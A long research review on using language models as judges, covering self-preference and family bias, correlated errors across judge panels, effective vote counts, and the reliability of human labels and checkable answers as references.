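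The assumption that quality and closeness are independent is doubtful when the oracle is a strong model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Sharing a developer added 2.2 percentage points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, lineage mattered more than accuracy. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy, one standard deviation, added about 1.4.

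If strong models tend to be close to a strong oracle, closeness is partly a sign of quality. It can then make the two rankings agree more without making either less accurate. With b = 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5 between q and s, the correlation between the two scores rises to 0.76, and each score's correlation with quality rises from 0.80 to 0.82.

### Overlaps in the GPT-4o study

Two of the fifteen models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from OpenAI, like the oracle. A third, the Allen Institute's Tülu 2, inherits from OpenAI's models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, list its training data. About half of the roughly 330,000 examples came from three sources:

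- 114,046 from ShareGPT, which *AIR* (2025) describes as a collection of GPT-4 conversations
- 20,000 from GPT4-Alpaca, which consists of GPT-4 outputs
- 30,000 from Open-Orca, also written by GPT-4

The version of Tülu 2 in the GPT-4o study was then preference-trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. Tülu 2 therefore learned from both GPT-4's writing and its preferences.

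Learning from OpenAI outputs didn't help Tülu 2 much. It came fourteenth of fifteen as a writer and thirteenth as a judge. Among all 23 models with AlignEval scores, it came last in Chatbot Arena's human ranking and second to last as a writer when GPT-4o judged the outputs. Other models in the study may also have learned from OpenAI outputs.

The baseline system is another source of overlap, because every pair that the fifteen models judged on Arena-Hard contained an answer by GPT-4. The fifteen models had an average win rate of 41.2%, which counts each of the 50.7% of pairs where GPT-4o reversed its verdict as half a win. GPT-4o must therefore have firmly preferred the model's answer on about 16% of all pairs and GPT-4's answer on about 33%. After the reversed pairs were filtered out, GPT-4's answer was the correct choice in about 68% of the remaining pairs, so a judge could reach that accuracy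 just by recognising GPT-4's answer and choosing it every time.

A judge that could do nothing but recognise GPT-4's answer and always choose it would have a kappa of about 0.36. Six of the fifteen models scored lower than that, so they evidently weren't using this shortcut, or not consistently. But a model that was familiar with GPT-4's style and favoured it could score somewhat higher as a judge without assessing the answers at all.

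The last overlap is that GPT-4o's verdicts are used both to rank the writers and to score the judges. In a related experiment, Kim and colleagues used the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the key for multiple-choice questions. Each of these judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

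#### Removing a whole family

Liu and colleagues removed only one model at a time, which can't rule out a family effect because GPT-4o mini stays in when GPT-3.5 Turbo is removed, and vice versa.

The published scores are enough to run the missing test. The correlations below are calculated from those scores and don't appear in the paper.

| Models removed from the fifteen | Models left | Correlation |
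|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.971 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 0.973 |
| OpenAI and Tülu 2 | 12 | 0.979 |
| Llama | 10 | 0.976 |
| Gemma | 12 | 0.965 |
| Qwen | 11 | 0.955 |

Removing the models related to the oracle raises the correlation by 0.008, whereas it should fall if those models were inflating it. However, a change this small means little with so few models.

Two recent benchmarks ran a related check by removing the judge instead of the models. In *AlienBench* (2026), four models shared a provider with one of the judges. Without that judge, three kept their rank and the fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, moved up. *DistressBench* (2026) rescored each model without any judge from its own developer. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.945 with the original, and the top model stayed the same. One model moved five places, which *DistressBench* attributes to going from three judges to two, because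 a majority of two has to be unanimous. Both checks concern how models rank as writers, so they don't show how removing related judges would affect the correlation between writing and judging.

#### How large would the bonus have to be?

Removing a family also removes information about how the other models rank, so it helps to estimate the effect directly. Results from Awuni and colleagues' four-family panel suggest that a judge adds about 5 points to a relative's chance of winning a comparison. If GPT-4o had given that bonus to its three relatives among the fifteen models, the bonus would have a standard deviation of 5 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 2 points, across the fifteen. The win rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so the bonus would account for (2/14)², or 2%, of their variance.

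Suppose closeness accounts for the same share of the variance in the judging scores. Reversing the earlier formula gives the correlation without it:

correlation without closeness = (observed correlation − share) / (1 − share)

With a share of 2%, this is 0.970, close to the observed 0.971. In the preference-leakage experiments, Gemini appeared to give models trained on its own answers a bonus of roughly 20 points. Even a bonus that large would have raised the correlation only from 0.957 to 0.971.

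This estimate treats closeness to GPT-4o as all or nothing, counting three models as related and twelve as unrelated. The real differences are probably more gradual, and Goel and colleagues found that models from different companies can make similar mistakes. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated relationship, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. If such hidden similarities to GPT-4o varied a lot among the twelve models counted as unrelated, closeness could account for more of the variance than this estimate allows.

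### Marking the judges against Claude's verdicts

A stronger test takes the generation and evaluation rankings from different oracles. Liu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label the same 2,671 pairs that GPT-4o had labeled for their AlignEval benchmark, so each of the 23 models has two scores as a judge, one for agreement with GPT-4o and one for agreement with Claude. The win rates come from GPT-4o's verdicts in both cases.

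If closeness to GPT-4o inflates the correlation, the correlation should fall when Claude supplies the answer key, because that closeness would then raise mainly the writing score. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the win rates and each judging score. These figures are also new calculations from the published scores.

| Models included | Number | Judges marked against GPT-4o | Judges marked against Claude |
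|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 | 0.893 | 0.916 |
| Without OpenAI and Anthropic | 18 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| The original fifteen | 15 | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| The original fifteen without OpenAI and Tülu 2 | 12 | 0.979 | 0.965 |

Changing the answer key barely changes the correlation for the original fifteen. Across all 23, the correlation is slightly higher when Claude supplies the key. So the main result doesn't depend on using the same oracle's verdicts twice, at least when the second oracle is another strong model.

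#### Where lineage does show

Lineage clearly affects some individual models, even though it doesn't raise the overall correlation. The table gives each model's kappa with the two oracles, with its rank among the 23 judges in brackets.

| Model | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with Claude | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 0.804 (2nd) | 0.670 (tied 7th) | −0.134 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.745 (4th) | 0.670 (tied 7th) | −0.075 |
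| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.270 (18th) | 0.233 (20th) | −0.037 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.700 (10th) | 0.739 (1st) | +0.039 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.620 (13th) | 0.620 (12th) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.808 (1st) | 0.734 (2nd) | −0.074 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.738 (7th) | 0.664 (9th) | −0.074 |

Most models agreed less with Claude than with GPT-4o, probably in part because the benchmark contains only pairs on which GPT-4o was consistent. Among the nine models from other developers with a kappa of at least 0.65 under GPT-4o, kappa was on average 0.060 lower under Claude. The drop was more than twice as large for GPT-4o's May version, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kappa rose.

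The changes are too large to be sampling error from the choice of pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's two scores imply that the oracles disagreed on at most about 23% of the pairs, which limits the sampling error in each change to about 0.02.

Liu and colleagues call this pattern self-preference, though strictly the oracle here is a later version of the same model or series. They note that GPT-4o also ranked its own earlier version first as a writer, and suggest using several oracles to reduce the bias. The effect seems to depend on how closely the models are related. GPT-4o mini's score dropped about as much as those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small, which have no known link to OpenAI. The comparison also can't show which oracle is wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth with GPT-4o as the oracle and first with a Claude oracle. GPT-4o may make mistakes that Claude models don't share, or the Claude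 oracle may make mistakes that other Claude models do share.

These local effects lower the overall correlation. With GPT-4o as the oracle, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second as a generator but tenth at predicting the oracle's verdicts. That gap of eight places accounts for about 30% of the sum of squared rank differences across all 23 models. With Claude as the oracle, GPT-4o has the largest gap, ranking first as a generator and tied for seventh as an evaluator. Both cases resemble the one-sided version of the formula, where closeness affects one score more than the other. This is why the correlation rises when the OpenAI and Anthropic models are left out.

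#### Limits of the comparison

Claude isn't a fully independent check on GPT-4o. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, label the logical relation between two sentences in each of 1,000 items. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs of models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o share a preference, such as for long answers, a model with the same preference would score well under both keys.

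The two keys also cover the same pairs. Each pair includes an answer by GPT-4, and the benchmark kept only pairs that GPT-4o judged consistently, so Claude's key leaves out pairs that Claude judged consistently but GPT-4o didn't. This filter should have left about 3,700 pairs from the fifteen models, but the benchmark has 2,671, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A more accurate oracle could also hide some inflation. Judging scores based on Claude's verdicts match Chatbot Arena's ranking slightly better than those based on GPT-4o's (0.885 versus 0.856). If Claude is the more accurate oracle, its accuracy alone would raise the correlation and might offset a drop caused by removing shared closeness to GPT-4o.

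Finally, Claude's verdicts were used only for the judging side. A full test would also have Claude compare all the models' answers with the baseline, giving one correlation for each of the four combinations of writing oracle and judging oracle. If the two same-oracle correlations were clearly higher than the two mixed ones, shared closeness would be a likely explanation.

### What a wide range of ability contributes

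The spread of ability among the models affects the correlation much more than any of these changes. The correlation of 0.44 among the 13 models that beat the baseline is one sign of this, but those models were selected using GPT-4o's own verdicts, so the selection may have favoured models that GPT-4o prefers. Selecting models by Chatbot Arena's human ranking avoids this problem.

| Models included | Range of win rates | Judges marked against GPT-4o | Judges marked against Claude |
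|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 that people ranked highest | 54.6% to 68.7% | 0.373 | 0.489 |
| The other 12 | 18.1% to 59.6% | 0.951 | 0.972 |

The weaker twelve include models as different as Gemma 2 2B and Mistral Small 24B, and nearly any sensible measure would rank the twelve in roughly the same order. The top eleven are much closer together. With only eleven models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be unlikely by chance, so neither of their correlations is clearly different from zero.

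The narrower range can account for most of this drop without any change in how writing and judging are related. The standard deviation of the win rates is 15.7 points across all 23 models but only 4.9 among the top eleven, or about a third as much. If real differences in ability shrink to a third, their variance shrinks to a ninth, while the noise stays the same. A correlation of 0.89 then becomes

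(0.89 / 9) / (0.89 / 9 + 0.11) = 0.47

This is only a rough guide for rank correlations, but 0.47 is close to the observed 0.37 and 0.49.

The same thing happens on other benchmarks. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared models' scores on a range of tests with how well the models scored answers after being trained to do so. Some tests correlated with that performance at 0.8 or more. Correlations were relatively low on the chat category, where every model scored between 90% and 95%, because the scores varied so little.

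Lineage also affects the correlation more when the models span a narrow range of quality. In the formula at the start, closeness with b = 0.4 raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.69. If the variance in quality falls to a ninth and nothing else changes, the correlation is 0.16 without closeness and 0.39 with it. A bias too small to affect a ranking from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o could therefore produce much of the agreement between rankings of leading models, where evaluators most need to tell models apart.

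The published scores can't show whether this happened among the top eleven models. Four of them come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Without those four, the correlation is 0.36 when the judges are marked against GPT-4o and 0.71 when they are marked against Claude. Only seven models remain, so moving one of them by a few places can change either figure substantially.

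## Does a panel of judges from several families break the circle?

In a panel, several judges assess the same answers separately, and the evaluator combines their verdicts by majority vote or averaging. A panel can remove much of the advantage a generator gets from being related to one judge. It can't remove errors that judges from different families share, and the evidence suggests they share many.

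### The case for several judges

One argument for panels is that favouritism should partly cancel out. Suppose a GPT judge adds 5 percentage points to a GPT model's chance of beating a Claude model, a Claude judge adds 5 to the Claude model's chance, and a Gemini judge favours neither. Neither model gains when the three judges' results are averaged.

The other argument is that a majority of independent voters is right more often than a single voter, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If each voter picks the right one of two options with probability p, independently of the rest, the majority of three voters is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term covers a unanimous correct vote, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly one voter can be wrong. With p = 0.7, this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. Larger panels follow the same pattern:

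| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

As a panel grows, the accuracy of its majority vote approaches 100% if each voter is right more than half the time, and zero if each is right less than half the time.

The last row matters even for good judges, because a judge that is right 70% of the time overall isn't 70% accurate on every question. Suppose nine judges are each 90% accurate on three-quarters of the questions and 10% accurate on the rest. Each is right 70% of the time, but the panel gets nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the others wrong, so its accuracy is 75%, not 90%. Adding more judges wouldn't raise it.

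The use of small models from different families as a panel of judges goes back largely to Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024). *Replacing Judges with Juries* compared a panel of Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as a single judge. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel agreed more closely with human annotators, with an average kappa of 0.85 against 0.77 for GPT-4. On Arena-Hard's prompts, its ranking of models was also closer to Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.778 against 0.667. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4.

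Pooling the votes explains only a small part of the gain on factual questions, since Haiku alone had an average kappa of 0.84. GPT-4 was a poor judge for this task with the standard prompt. On one question set, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725, close to the panel's 0.763.

The evidence that the panel reduced bias is stronger. On a set of multi-step questions, Verga and colleagues compared each judge's estimate of a model's accuracy with the human estimate. The differences had a standard deviation of 6.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.2 for the panel.

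### How many votes nine judges are worth

Kohli tested nine judges from seven families and found that they did not vote independently. Their errors on 1,000 human-labelled sentence pairs had an average correlation of 0.391.

The effective number of votes expresses this overlap as the number of independent judges that would give an equally stable average. If each vote has variance v and every two votes have correlation r, the average of k votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

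n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five such judges would give 1.95. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/r, which here is 2.56.

To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones at each of three difficulty levels, but independently of one another.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
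|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the task with the 0.391 correlation, the panel beat its best member by two items in a thousand. On the other three tasks, the best member alone did better than the panel.

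But an evaluator without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best, and the best judge varied by dataset. Qwen3 32B came first on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The average judge was right on 67.5% of MNLI pairs, 4.5 points below the panel. A panel therefore protects an evaluator from relying on a poor judge, even if it improves little on a good one.

Agreement within the panel was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it appears. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar ability would almost never all choose the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were still more trustworthy than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where the judges disagreed.

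Some of the shared errors come from ambiguous questions. Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had no label that at least half of the people chose, so the judges' "wrong" answer may have been a reasonable reading. Kohli also simulated ten people by drawing ten human labels at random for each pair, so their votes on any given pair were independent. Their errors still overlapped because some pairs were ambiguous, and the ten votes were worth 5.8 independent votes. That much ambiguity can't explain why the nine models' votes were worth only 2.18, and they were worth only 2.67 even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

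#### Why weighting the votes barely helped

Giving more weight to better judges helped little in Kohli's test. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires human labels, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so this method gave them nearly equal weights.

Another method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others, without human labels. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. When judges share mistakes, the method overrates those that make the common error and underrates those that correctly disagree. It did better on the explanation task, where it closed 10.5% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one, the largest gain from either method on any of the four tasks.

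A third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with the others'. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on the explanation task from 88.7% to 86.2%. Weights can change the panel's verdict when the judges disagree, but they can't correct a mistake that all the judges make.

### Errors that cross family lines

Kohli's nine judges aren't unusual in sharing errors. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models and found that nearly all pairs chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

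They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, which is closer to what a judge does than answering a quiz. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This may overstate the overlap, because any error in a human rating affects both models' differences. In a simulation based on the models' ratings, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the fewer than 1% expected if the firms chose independently.

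Newer models and larger panels haven't solved the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the test with 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the three tasks with 100 human labels per item, the 32 judges were worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 votes, and the panel beat its best member on only one task.

Counting each verdict as right or wrong ignores how the 100 human labels divide. If 60 people choose one label and 40 another, a good panel might split in a similar way. Li and colleagues also compared the panel's split with the human one. On this measure, the 32 judges reproduced human opinion about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. Doubling the panel to 64 similar models would add the equivalent of an estimated 0.12 people at most.

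Choosing one judge from each family doesn't help much either. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The three pairs with the most similar errors all crossed family lines:

| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.603 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.588 |
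| Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout | 0.435 |

Selecting judges by their measured errors works somewhat better than selecting them by brand. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with judges whose errors overlapped less. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the panels and measured their accuracy on the same items. The method also needs human labels to identify the errors.

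Even adding a different kind of judge may not make a panel much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models and decision models, an alternative type of judge, made correlated errors. The language models also made nearly all of the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. Disagreement among the human raters may account for some of these errors.

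### Balancing the panel, and leaving out relatives

A judge's score for an answer can be split into four parts:

score = quality + shared error + family preference + the judge's own error

Averaging scores over a panel shrinks the judges' individual errors if those errors are unrelated. The judges' preference for their own families cancels out of the ranking if every generator has one relative on the panel and all the judges favour their relatives equally. Adding judges doesn't shrink an error they all share, so if every judge adds 10 points for a bulleted list, the panel's average also rises by 10 points.

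In practice, family preference cancels only partly. Suppose a Gemma judge adds 6 points to its relative's chance of winning and a Llama judge adds 2. If the other two judges on a panel of four are neutral, the Gemma model keeps an advantage of (6 − 2)/4, or 1 point, over the Llama model. A generator with no relative on the panel is also at a disadvantage against one that has a relative.

The choice of judges on a panel can change many individual verdicts. Awuni and colleagues, whose crossed design showed that judges from four families favoured related models, used a balanced panel of one judge from each family as their reference. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two generators gave a different outcome from the reference in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. Using only the Qwen judge changed 22.1%,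 and using only the Gemma judge changed 58.3%.

Family preference can't explain all of these changes. The Gemma judge mostly chose based on the order of the answers, so its verdicts would have differed from the panel's even if it had no family preference. Close comparisons can also flip when the judges change, even if none is related to a generator. To isolate the effect of family, an evaluator would need to know how often outcomes change when one unrelated judge replaces another.

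Awuni and colleagues recommend that no generator's family should dominate the panel, and that evaluators report how the results change with its membership. A stricter rule is to exclude any judge from the generator's own family. This removes judges known to be related to the generator, but different generators are then scored by different panels. Suppose three judges give the same answer 60, 70 and 80 because they differ in strictness. A generator related to the strictest judge would average 75 with that judge excluded, while an equally good generator related to the most lenient judge would average 65. An evaluator can avoid this by adjusting for each judge's strictness first. In pairwise comparisons, the evaluator can exclude judges related to either generator, but a panel of four families then has only two judges left for each comparison.

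*DistressBench*, whose ranking barely changed under this rule, also compared each model's change in score with the change expected from losing any judge. Eleven of its 25 models shared a developer with one of the three judges, and none gained materially from that connection. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the judges, graded its own answers more harshly than the other judges did.

Even if the panel excludes the Claude judge when scoring a Claude model, it could still include a Gemini judge whose errors correlate with Claude's at 0.60.

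Using a balanced panel as the oracle would reduce the part of the generation-evaluation correlation that comes from being related to a single judge. But a model that shares the panel's common taste would still score higher as both writer and judge.

### When the consensus is the error

Some methods go further than averaging and train the judges' scores to agree. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models compare one another's answers to Arena-Hard prompts and gave each model a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses, as in chess. They then trained a small neural network to adjust how much each verdict changes the ratings, using the average of all ten judges' ratings as the target and no human labels.

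They justify this with a simplified model in which each judge's bias moves part of the way towards the average bias:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

Here α is between 0 and 1, and a lower value pulls the judges closer together. This can't increase the total size of the biases, ignoring their signs, but it leaves the average bias unchanged. Suppose two judges overrate a model by 30 points and a third rates it correctly, so the average bias is 20. With α = 0.5, the biases become 25, 25 and 10. The judges now agree more closely, but their average is still 20 points too high, and the third judge now overrates the model too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

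On 100 new prompts with human labels, the method reduced the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human scores from 0.651 to 0.812. The weaker judges improved most. However, averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, so an evaluator who already has all ten sets of ratings would do better to average them.

A variant of the method shows that agreement among judges can be misleading. The full version accounts for how similar each answer is to the one the judge would write, which helps discount self-preference. Without that information, the judges agreed even more closely, with the spread down by 66.2%, but their correlation with human scores fell to 0.510, which was worse than with no adjustment. Without human labels to check against, this variant would have looked better than the full version.

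Judges can also share a standard that people don't, even if they weren't trained to agree. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five judges from different companies and three people scored each answer on three criteria. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person.

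| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

Task quality measures whether an answer meets requirements that can be verified. On this criterion, the judges agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with one another. On the two more subjective criteria, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. An evaluator who saw only the judges' agreement with each other couldn't tell that they were applying a different standard from people.

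The researchers then averaged the scores from different numbers of judges and compared each average with the average score from two people, using the third person as a benchmark. They report agreement as an angle, and the table gives the equivalent correlation.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (projected) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
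| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Averaging the judges' scores helped on all three criteria. Two judges were enough to match a single person on task quality, but even an unlimited panel would fall slightly short on the other two. This comparison favors the panel, because an unlimited panel averages away all of its judges' individual errors, while one person's score still includes individual error that averaging would reduce.

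Mukherjee and colleagues also tested for family preference on a second set of answers, about health, in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two of the three generators had a judge from their own family, and these judges rated those generators' answers no differently than the other judges did. When judges chose the better of two answers, their agreement (kappa) was 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people. Balancing the families on that panel would have made little difference, because it had no measurable family preference to cancel.

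## What can human labels and checkable answers settle?

Showing that a group of models is right requires an outside reference, which is a standard of quality that doesn't come from any model related to those being judged. Agreement among the models isn't enough, however close it is. The usual references are human labels and answers that a program can check.

The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates the problem with an example from search evaluation. BM25 is a classic method that ranks documents by keywords. Suppose an evaluator defines the relevant documents for each query as the top 20 that BM25 returns. BM25 then gets a perfect score, and any other method loses points for returning different documents, even when they are better.

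A subtler version occurs when developers build a model judge into their search systems, for example to reorder results. Human assessors have confirmed that this improves the systems. But if an evaluator then ranks the systems with the same judge, the ranking increasingly rewards agreeing with the judge. Using a panel of judges from several model families doesn't solve this, because developers can build the whole panel into their systems too. The essay therefore recommends fresh human judgements for every new round of systems, since developers can also train on old human labels.

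### When answers can be checked

Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested the link between writing and judging in their self-preference experiments, without using a preference oracle. For each of the eleven judges, they compared the share of questions it answered correctly with its judging accuracy, which is how often it chose the correct answer from pairs where exactly one was correct. The correlations below are Pearson's, which use the scores themselves instead of ranks. The intervals are rough calculations based on the number of models.

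| Task | Correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.94 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.71 | 0.19 to 0.92 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 0.90 | 0.65 to 0.97 |

With only eleven models, the differences between tasks could easily be due to chance. But all three correlations are clearly positive, and neither score depends on another model's judgments.

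The design creates some of the correlation, because every pair includes the judge's own answer. A judge could always pick its own answer against an opponent that is right half the time and makes unrelated mistakes. If that judge answers 80% of questions correctly, its own answer is the correct one in 80% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer, so its judging accuracy is also 80%. At 40% correct, its judging accuracy would be 40%. Across a group of such judges, answering accuracy and judging accuracy would correlate perfectly even if none of them read the answers.

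Real judges do read the answers, but strong ones still often choose their own wrong answers over correct ones. Having each judge compare two other models' answers would be a cleaner test.

Chen, Wei and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to open-ended work, partly because it often contains checkable parts, such as the factual claims in a persuasive essay. That expectation is reasonable for the factual claims, but we can't use an answer key to check whether the essay is persuasive.

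### When people rank the models

For open-ended answers, the outside reference has to come from people. Liu and colleagues compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's human ranking of 23 models. The benchmarks included AlignEval, which scores models only on how well they judge, and IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as format requirements. Liu and colleagues also averaged each model's IFEval rank with its rank on each of the other benchmarks.

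| Benchmark | What the model does | Correlation with human ranking | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | judges | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | judges | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| HelpSteer3, human labels | judges | 0.813 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4o as judge, on Arena-Hard's prompts | writes | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard | writes | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | writes | 0.746 | 0.925 |
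| IFEval | follows checkable instructions | 0.919 | |

AlignEval's correlations with the human ranking are high, which supports the idea that models that judge better also tend to write better by human standards. But IFEval alone correlates more strongly, even though it uses no judge and doesn't measure which answers people prefer. A benchmark can evidently reach a correlation of 0.9 with the human ranking just by tracking general ability.

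Adding the judging score to IFEval raises the correlation by only 0.027. With 23 models, moving one model seven places to its correct rank would produce most of that gain.

The gap between weak and strong models also inflates these figures. Among the eleven models that people ranked highest, AlignEval's published scores correlate with the human ranking at only 0.41 when GPT-4o supplies the labels and 0.56 when Claude does. GPT-4o's verdicts on the models' answers correlate with the human ranking at 0.62. With so few models, AlignEval's two correlations could be due to chance, so they are little evidence that AlignEval can order the leading models.

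Using human labels as the answer key didn't help either. HelpSteer3 measures how well models predict human preferences, yet it correlated less with the human ranking than AlignEval did. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer3's prompts were less carefully chosen.

AlignEval can also be gamed. Its pairs and labels are fixed, so a developer could train a model to predict the labels without making it a better writer. The correlation between judging and writing was measured on models whose developers weren't trying to do this, and it might not hold if they were. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Averaging AlignEval scores with IFEval scores reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since IFEval only adds a requirement that the model write answers that follow instructions.

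### How reliable is the human reference?

Human labels are independent of the models, but they aren't always right. Chatbot Arena's data collection is opaque. Its ranking may also be biased, so Liu and colleagues used the version that adjusts for the style of the answers.

Adjusting for style can also remove real differences in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on a set of summaries. People had given longer summaries higher scores, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. On LLMBar, where length was unrelated to the human labels, the correction helped. People may prefer longer summaries because they contain more information or just because they look thorough, and the scores alone can't show which.

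Experts also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 labels from OpenAI's medical benchmark. Physicians, usually two per case, marked whether a model's answer met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.4.

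Physicians disagreed mostly about answers of middling quality. A few unusually strict or lenient physicians don't explain the disagreement, since differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the prompt multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer prompts should therefore reduce disagreement somewhat, though most of it would remain.

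Hiding the models' names doesn't guarantee that raters are impartial. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared work by models and by human experts in 44 occupations. The raters weren't told who had produced each piece, but they may have been able to guess, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

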